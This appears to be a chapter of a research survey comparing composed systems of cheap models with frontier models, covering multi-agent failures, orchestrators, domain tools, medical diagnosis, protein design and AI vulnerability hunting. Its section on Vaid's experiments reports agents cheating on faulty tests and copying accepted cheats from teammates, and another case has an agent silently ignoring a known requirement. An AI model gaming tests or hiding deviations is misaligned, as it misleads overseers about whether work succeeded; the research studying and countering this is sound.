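In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, grouped into three categories, from 150 records of agents at work. They then applied the list to 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks.

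| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result superficially |

In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an e-mail address. The second agent had read that the service required a phone number, but it tried the e-mail address anyway without telling the supervisor. The login failed, although each agent had part of what they needed.

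A better model would probably remove many of these failures, including repeated steps and ignored instructions, and it might also have questioned the e-mail address. Anthropic's experiments support this, since newer models merged far more of their code and Mythos 5 was much better at sharing decisive facts. But Cemri and colleagues also raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points with two changes to a system's design while keeping the same model, so some failures came from the design. A stronger model can still fail if no component checks the finished product against the original request, or if a worker never receives a fact it needs.

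The shares don't show how many failures a better model would prevent, because a single category can include some that it would prevent and some that it wouldn't. They are also based on systems from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have probably changed the proportions.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

Sharing more information reduces the losses from handovers, but it also lets one agent's fault spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong number the test expected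 for that input.

When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone therefore does little to protect a team. If 7% of agents cheat independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 will cheat, and if the check accepts that agent's program, nearly all the others may copy it.

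Agents cheated partly because the record made cheating look permitted. When the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading, because the record still showed agents a method that worked. When a model reviewed the programs, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

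Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several 256-agent networks, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure after three rounds was 12%.

A short handover can leave out bad examples as well as useful facts, and in one experiment this loss of context helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

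The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every honest program failed the visible test, so the pressure to cheat was unusually strong. The experiments therefore show that a fault can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary work. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and he leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

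### How capable the orchestrator has to be

An orchestrator has to work out how to divide a task, tell each worker what it needs to know and notice when the results do not fit together. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the orchestrator's ability matters by giving different orchestrators the same pool of inexpensive workers. The orchestrator cannot use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the task. The benchmark has 400 problems in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, downloading the right versions of files and filling in tables from web searches.

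| System | Average over eight tasks | Downloading files | Web search tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 directing workers | 50.5 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing workers | 43.5 | 61.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B directing workers | 40.6 | 67.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-30B directing workers | 25.2 | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| Best score by a worker alone | 24.4 | 45.7 | 8.1 |

With the same workers available, the strongest orchestrator scored twice as high as the weakest. Under Qwen3-30B, a weak orchestrator, the team was hardly better on average than the best worker alone, and it did much worse at downloading files. On mathematics, however, the team scored 69, compared with 32 for the best worker. Qwen3-30B often cost more than a larger model from the same family and got worse results.

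Combining the workers' results, which is what the third premise requires, was the weakest skill overall, especially for the weaker models.

Gao and colleagues also report that the team beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four tasks. But the single agents in their main results are models from the worker pool, so much of the team's advantage may come from its strong orchestrator. The main results do not include GPT-5.4 working alone with tools, a comparison that would show whether directing weaker workers is better than having the strong model do the work itself.

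Some of the skill can be written down. Gao and colleagues had a model turn records of GPT-5.4's runs into advice on how to divide tasks and which worker to choose. They gave the advice to four other orchestrators on four tasks, and scores rose in 14 of the 16 combinations. With the advice, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for writing long surveys rose from 40.5 to 51.4, above the 48.2 that GPT-5.4 scored without it. The advice came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

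A developer without a frontier model can therefore borrow some of the orchestrator's skill, or do without it when a person can plan the stages in advance. When each task needs a new plan, a system of cheap worker models still needs a strong model to direct it.

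## What domain tools, databases and specialist models add

A designer can supply knowledge that a system's cheap models lack by adding a component that does one thing better than a general model. Dividing the task among the cheap models does not supply that knowledge. The component may be a database of facts the general model never learned, a solver or simulator that calculates what the model would otherwise estimate, or a specialist model trained on data the general model wasn't. For one patient, a hospital might use a database to list the drugs she already takes, a program to calculate a dose from her weight and kidney function, and an image model to read her scan.

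Domain tools, databases and specialist models support the first premise because they let ordinary models do parts of a task that would otherwise need a better model. This advantage lasts only until the next general model can learn to do those parts itself.

### Databases and missing facts

Suppose a model can supply a share k of the facts that a set of questions requires without searching. A search finds each missing fact with probability r, and the model correctly uses a fact it is given with probability u. Its accuracy is then k + (1−k)ru. The table assumes r = 0.9, with u = 0.8 for a weak model and u = 0.95 for a strong one.

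| Facts needed | Model | Without the database | With the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Weak (knows 40%) | 40% | 83% |
| Published | Strong (knows 90%) | 90% | 99% |
| Private | Weak (knows none) | 0% | 72% |
| Private | Strong (knows none) | 0% | 86% |

The database cuts the strong model's lead on published facts from 50 points to about 15. Both models need the database for private facts, and the strong model still does better on these because it makes better use of what it finds.

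Models memorize more published facts as they get larger. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that models with 30 million parameters gained most from each unit of retrieved text. The gains were much smaller in larger models and had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters. Between 72% and 92% of the benefit remained when the database held only text from the models' own training data, so retrieval mostly gave small models information they had been trained on but had not memorized.

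A test in fusion research shows the same pattern in current models. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Retrieval improved a smaller model's score but made no statistically significant difference to a frontier model's score.

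A database does little for a model that cannot use what it retrieves. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured u almost directly, by giving small models questions they could not answer alone together with a passage that contained the answer. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 14.6% correctly, one with 1.5 billion answered 10%, and one with 360 million answered none. The scoring required an exact match, so it may have missed some correct answers worded differently. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval approached larger ones on questions that a cited passage could answer, but that model size still mattered for complex reasoning.

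A database therefore has lasting value when it holds facts that are private or too recent for any model's training data, such as a company's contracts or this morning's stock levels. A stronger model cannot work these out, but it loses that disadvantage as soon as someone gives it access to the database.

### Exact tools

A model's occasional mistakes add up over a long calculation, whereas a program that performs the same steps is almost always right if it receives the right inputs. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and can write simple programs itself, so a calculator gives no lasting advantage. A simulator that took a research group years to build is harder to replace, and even a very strong model will usually get better results by running it than by estimating its output.

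Setting up the calculation still takes skill. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested this by comparing each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without access to PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water.

| Model | Gain from the simulator (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.0 |

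The simulator at first made a weaker model, Gemini Flash 3, less accurate, because the model used up its permitted steps navigating the interface and often gave no answer. With an interface that needed less navigation, the model gained 8.5 points.

*Crucible* (2026) found much the same in chemistry research. Its 1,078 tasks include planning how to make a molecule and analysing test results, and the models work inside software that chemists use. With every tool disabled, all 14 models scored substantially lower. The better models had generally gained more from the tools, so exact tools widened the gap between models in this test, whereas retrieval had narrowed it in the fusion test.

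Tools can let a small model match a much larger one when they perform nearly all of the task. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) gave tools to Llama-3.1-8B and to DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. Each model did better on two of the four prediction tasks, and they performed about equally well overall. This is probably because the models only had to pass a molecule to the right program and report the number it returned. On the Crucible tasks, a model also has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the result.

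Tools also introduce errors. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test on scientific images, eleven models could run code, search the web or both. All eleven were more accurate with tools, which corrected 708 errors but introduced 250 new ones.

Experiments that remove tools do not establish that exact calculation caused the gain. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that removing a tool also removes the information it displays. In its test of agents that query databases, a read-only substitute showed the same information as the tool but could not act. In one case, agents did better with the substitute than with the tool, even though removing the tool had made it seem indispensable. Some of the loss in *Crucible* may likewise come from losing the information that the chemistry software displays.

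### Specialist models

A specialist model has learned from data in one field, such as medical scans or protein sequences. If the data are public text, a general model has probably learned from much of it too. Radha and colleagues tested this with Prospero, a specialist model for fusion. They trained an open-weight model with 49 billion parameters on about 1.3 million scientific documents from public collections, then on about a million questions with worked answers. Prospero scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the original model, but frontier models with no such training scored highest. They recommended testing existing models, with and without retrieval, before paying for specialised training.

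A specialist has a more durable advantage if its data are private or in a form that general models handle poorly. Predicting how a protein's chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape, for example, is very different from continuing a sentence. Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released specialist protein models and a map of 6.8 billion proteins (Axios, *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins*, 2026).

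A general model can absorb a specialist by training on the same data, but this can damage its other abilities. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, taught a general language model to produce protein structures with the help of a pretrained structure component. Its accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. A better mix of training data may avoid this loss. Prospero also got worse at general science questions partway through training, mostly because it left more of them unanswered, but a better mix eventually made it better at them than the original model. Until such mixes are routine, it is simpler to keep the specialist as a separate component.

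### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Medical diagnosis requires general medical knowledge, which a model can learn in training, and facts about the particular patient, which it has to get some other way. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the diagnostician has to ask for those facts. The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, and *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as diagnostic puzzles that end in a confirmed answer.

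The diagnostician, a doctor or an AI system, first reads a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, revealing a finding only on request. If the published case does not include a requested test, this model invents a result consistent with the rest of the file, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model, OpenAI's o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Each case costs $300 per visit plus the price of the tests.

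Microsoft's entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. The panel then agrees on its next question, test or diagnosis. A more expensive version runs several panels separately and uses another panel to choose the final answer.

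| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 focused on an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel's hypotheses included poisoning in the hospital from the start. When questioned, the patient admitted drinking the sanitiser, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

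The panel improved the accuracy of models from several developers by 11 percentage points on average, and weaker models generally gained more. The gains were statistically significant for every model except OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, whose costs fell significantly instead. For o3, a single panel added 3.3 points and several panels added 6.9.

The structure therefore narrowed the gap between models, but probably not enough for a much weaker model to catch up. Even with twice the average gain, GPT-4o would reach only about 71%, below o3 alone. The system's best results also depended on o3, then one of the strongest models available, so they are evidence that structure helps a strong model, but not that it can replace one.

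The panel may account for less of the cost saving than it appears to. The prompt for o3 alone included an instruction to order enough tests and did not mention money, while one of the panel's doctors had the job of avoiding waste. Telling o3 to economise might have achieved part of the saving without a panel. The several-panel version also had more attempts at each case than o3 alone.

The comparison with physicians is weaker still. The most accurate of the 21 was right 41% of the time, but all of them were generalists, 17 in primary care, and a general practitioner would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. They also worked without search engines, reference books or colleagues. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this did not put them at a disadvantage, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

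None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that looks for rare diseases might do well on these cases but order needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this and called for trials in everyday care before anyone draws conclusions about clinical benefit.

### OpenAI's protein designs

Protein design has recently become a test of whether general models can replace specialist ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* described an earlier project that used GPT-4b micro, a model trained specially on proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code.

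The main laboratory experiment described in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, and a specialist model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids. Two more specialist models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then filtered the candidates, and a partner company made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target.

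The 10.9% measures the whole pipeline, and a good filter can account for much of it. If only 1% of the proposed designs would attach, and a filter keeps half of those and 5% of the rest, about 9% of the designs that reach the laboratory will attach. The experiment therefore doesn't show how good GPT-6.2's own proposals were.

RFdiffusion, a specialist model that generates protein shapes, had a success rate of 19% in its original 2023 study, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Success rates are not directly comparable because, as OpenAI pointed out, they depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as attachment.

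GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure and wrote new amino-acid sequences for it. In one set of redesigned antibody fragments, 128 of 182 bound their target, and in another, 179 of 272 did. This is good evidence that a general model can do some of the sequence design that SolubleMPNN did in the first experiment.

The results on computer benchmarks varied widely between tasks.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist model |
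|---|---|---|
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing a protein around a given feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

On the design task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only a newer internal OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion. OpenAI noted that some scores may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public. Specialist models are also improving. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes a newer version that is ten times as fast as an earlier one, so a model that beats RFdiffusion does not necessarily beat the best specialist.

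General models have quickly taken over parts of protein design, but predicting a protein's structure from its sequence remains far beyond them. A composed system still needs a specialist model for that step, even when it contains a frontier model. OpenAI itself still sells a specialised life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which became generally available to eligible organisations in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

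### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known case against relying on specialised knowledge, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human expertise by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount available were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade, while a rule an expert wrote at the start is no better than before. As Sutton recounts, many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of chess, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

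The five doctors in Microsoft's panel are built-in expertise of this kind, because people wrote down how a diagnosis should proceed. The panel improved accuracy least for the models that already reasoned well, which is consistent with Sutton's argument. It supports the argument only weakly, though, because those models also had less room to improve.

His argument applies less well to private data and exact tools. A patient's potassium level last Tuesday is an observation, and no amount of computation can recover it from general medical knowledge. An exact tool is more like the rules of chess, which were also built into the program that beat Kasparov. Its search chose among the moves the rules allowed. Similarly, a model can use a simulator to test many ideas, which uses computation to get better answers. His argument is stronger against a simulator whose equations only approximate nature,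 because a model trained on enough measurements might eventually predict better.

Specialist models have a narrow purpose, but many learn from large amounts of data with general methods, as Sutton recommended. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, made this argument about proteins in a Latent.Space podcast interview, suggesting that biological modelling may improve with scale as language modelling did. If so, whether general models absorb these specialists will depend mainly on who has the data and is willing to commit the computation. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson has held so far but asks for which kinds of problem it will continue to hold.

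Private data and exact tools do not favour weak models in particular, even where they remain valuable. A frontier model can query the same database and run the same simulator, and in the chemistry tests the stronger models used the tools better. A system of weaker models keeps an advantage only if its owner can deny others access to the data or tools, as a hospital can with its patients' records.

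## Finding software flaws: small models in a pipeline against Claude Mythos

Searching open-source software for flaws is a good test of whether ordinary models in a pipeline can match a frontier model, because the code is public, unlike a hospital's data, and crash detectors are free. The model to match was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

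### The stages of security research

A researcher first has to choose where to look. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, can have tens of thousands of files, and most of them contain nothing an attacker could use. Spotting a flaw means reading one piece of code and noticing what is wrong with it, for example that it copies a visitor's name into a space for 96 characters without checking the length. To confirm the flaw, the researcher has to show that the code fails and that an outsider can reach it. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking over the machine.

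A defender can stop after the repair, while an attacker skips it and builds an exploit. The stages also differ in how easily a system can check its own work. It can confirm many memory errors, in which code reads or writes outside the space meant for its data, by running the program, and it can test an exploit by trying it. But no automatic check shows that the system skipped the file containing the flaw.

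### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Eight months before the Mythos announcement, the AI Cyber Challenge had shown that language models could do the defensive stages when combined with conventional analysis tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest to date for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws.

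For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software totalling 54 million lines of code. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, said the seven finalists had used language models alongside static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the code, often with a fuzzer, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes.

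DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results and corrects an earlier count of 70 planted flaws.

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The finalists submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of these, all in Java. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million calls to language models. The rest, more than three quarters of the total, went on other computing, which probably includes the fuzzing.

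In these percentages, a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so the best single system must have scored lower unless it found everything the others did. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave each team credits for their models. The competition is therefore good evidence that language models and conventional tools work well together, but it did not test whether weak models could replace strong ones or ask for working attacks.

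### What Anthropic claimed and how it ran the model

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about a month the model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. Outsiders could verify very little at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

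The harness was simple. A copy of Mythos Preview first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Other copies then each started on one of the highest-rated files, with a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. Each copy could read the whole project, run it, and add debugging code to check suspected bugs. A crash detector called AddressSanitizer confirmed memory errors, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important.

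Mythos Preview therefore also worked inside a composed system, with a ranking stage, a pool of workers and two verifiers. This system differs from the others in this comparison because it uses a strong model at every stage.

Two of Mythos Preview's discoveries became the standard test cases. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. Carlini and colleagues call this flaw relatively straightforward. Mythos Preview found it after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, then wrote a working exploit with no human help. The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash the machine. It is much harder to see because it requires two seemingly contradictory conditions, which can both hold only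 when very large numbers wrap around to negative ones.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the famous flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, responded within days. Fort, its founder and chief scientist, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in security lies in the system around the model, not the model itself.

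Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length value. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD test was also a single call about isolated code, but with a stronger hint. The prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), quotes the prompt and treats the hint as close to giving away the answer. Even so, only one model worked out the whole flaw.

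After a reader asked whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw was gone, Fort also tested the repaired function.

| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that judged the repaired FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
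| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

In 13 of the 19 runs on repaired code, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. This makes its perfect score on the original code much less impressive, because a model that calls both versions unsafe has not told them apart. In a kernel of mostly sound code, its false alarms would far outnumber its few real findings.

Fort acknowledged most of this. He wrote that the results were an upper limit on how well the models would search a full codebase, that he had not tested discovery or exploitation with tools, and that Mythos Preview was almost certainly outstanding. He argued that a good harness narrows the search to the right function anyway, as Anthropic's narrowed it to the right file. But his test began after that step, so it could not show that cheap models can narrow the search themselves.

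### Semgrep's rerun with whole files

Semgrep, which develops code-scanning software, gave the models less help. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Three were frontier models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts per file.

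None of the 80 answers explained either flaw completely. On the OpenBSD file, one answer explained part of the flaw and ten mentioned the right function but gave a different bug as the main finding. On the FreeBSD file, the figures were two and eight.

The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. The three frontier models then identified the FreeBSD function as the source of the flaw in every run, though none explained the flaw fully. On the OpenBSD function, four of 40 answers contained all three elements of the flaw, but the conclusion in one of them was that the code was safe.

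This is strong evidence that choosing where to look is a large part of the problem, for frontier models as well as small ones. It is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead, because Semgrep did not test it. Eight attempts are also few, since a model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time. Anthropic had made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, although most were presumably on other files.

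### An automated search with cheap models

To test his argument on a whole codebase, Fort built the missing stage. *System Over Model* describes the result, nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that reads every file instead of choosing where to look. A cheap model first writes a security briefing on each file, covering where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. A second call looks for flaws, with examples of common memory errors in its instructions. The model then reviews each finding several times and can search the rest of the code for a word or name. A final call makes the decision.

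Fort ran six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times each, before and after the repair. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function every time in the first test, but it did not do so in any of its three runs in this test, where it had a briefing on the file and had to review its own findings.

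Fort's result looks far better than Semgrep's, partly because they scored runs differently. Fort counted a run as a success if the flaw was among the findings that survived, whereas Semgrep gave little credit unless it was the main finding. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, but each time it proposed another bug first. Fort also knew that the flaw was a memory error when he wrote the instructions for memory errors, though these are the most common kind of serious flaw in C code.

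He then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. People examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants and reported several real bugs, including a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one bug and were still assessing the memory error when Fort wrote. All the model calls for this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

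These bugs are better evidence than any rediscovery, because no one could have built hints about them into the system. But the $100 covers only producing the list, not checking it. Checking all 35 findings would take most of a working week if each took an hour. Fort does not say how many findings were false alarms, and he does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. He also expected such a simple scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

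The independent replication *System Over Model, Tested* measured false alarms by running Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Both models missed the known flaw on the first run. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that was not in the code, but it found the flaw in all 17 later runs on that file. GPT-OSS-20b spotted the flaw but did not establish whether it was real. The finding survived 11 of 14 repeat reviews.

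The misses were therefore mostly due to chance, but the false alarms were not. Gemma's first run marked 30 findings as valid. Only one was a real defect, for a precision of about 3%, and it was not the known flaw. An extra stage, in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach each problem, reduced the 30 findings to 5. When the replication ran the known flaw through this stage separately, the stage kept it all five times. The stage cut the human work by five sixths without a better model, though people still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

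### Provos's workflow

Niels Provos, who committed the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998, described a more elaborate system than Fort's in an article that also appeared on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. An orchestrator decides which agent works next. It never reads the code under examination and relies on a journal in which the agents record what they have tried. Each agent starts with an empty context and reads what it needs from disk. The agents look for suspected flaws by reading the code, then test them by running it, first one function at a time and then, if necessary, on a complete virtual machine.

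An early version, run on the old OpenBSD code, identified the flaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but could not run the system to prove it. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash. This was the only test in this dispute in which an automated workflow found the OpenBSD flaw, but Provos knew what he was looking for, and the proof depended on his guidance.

The later runs are more informative. After Provos improved the workflow, it found previously unknown flaws in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 ran the whole search without steering, found an 18-year-old memory flaw and wrote a test that triggered it under a crash detector. Provos switched to Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was because he considered it better at such deep analysis. In another project, Opus 4.6 found the flaw but needed some human help to demonstrate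 it in the complete program.

An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens as either, so its cost was similar to Sonnet's. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow. The composed system therefore made the work possible with a less capable model, but the model still needed a minimum level of capability.

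*Code-Augur* (2026) reports a similar result with a harness that infers what a program is supposed to guarantee. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the harness took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. But this was a single, known flaw, and *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) warns that a model can succeed on public flaws because of what it saw in training.

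The tests on the two famous flaws differ mainly in how much help the models had.

| Test | What the models started from | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | Whole project, one file to focus on | File ranking, debugger, crash detector | Found both flaws, exploited FreeBSD's |
| Eight small or cheap models (Fort) | One function | Role of the code, and a hint about the OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD 8 of 8, OpenBSD 1 of 8 in full |
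| Five models (Semgrep) | One whole file | None beyond the request | No complete answer in 80 |
| Six models in nano-analyzer (Fort) | One whole file | Briefing, examples of memory errors, repeated review | FreeBSD in 13 of 18 runs |
| Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.6 (Provos, via APNIC) | Old OpenBSD code | Agents with a shared journal, then steering by hand | OpenBSD identified, then proved |

### Several models in one harness

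Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with early access to Mythos Preview, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories, using a harness it already used for other models. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models in the same harness found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They would describe an interesting bug well but stop without showing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack and wrote code to prove that the attack worked.

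Cloudflare gives no counts, and it had used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Its account of the harness better supports the case for composition, because even the strongest model needed this structure to cover much code. A single coding agent in a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of it before its context filled up. Cloudflare therefore ran about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one area. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and another traced whether outside data could reach the bug.

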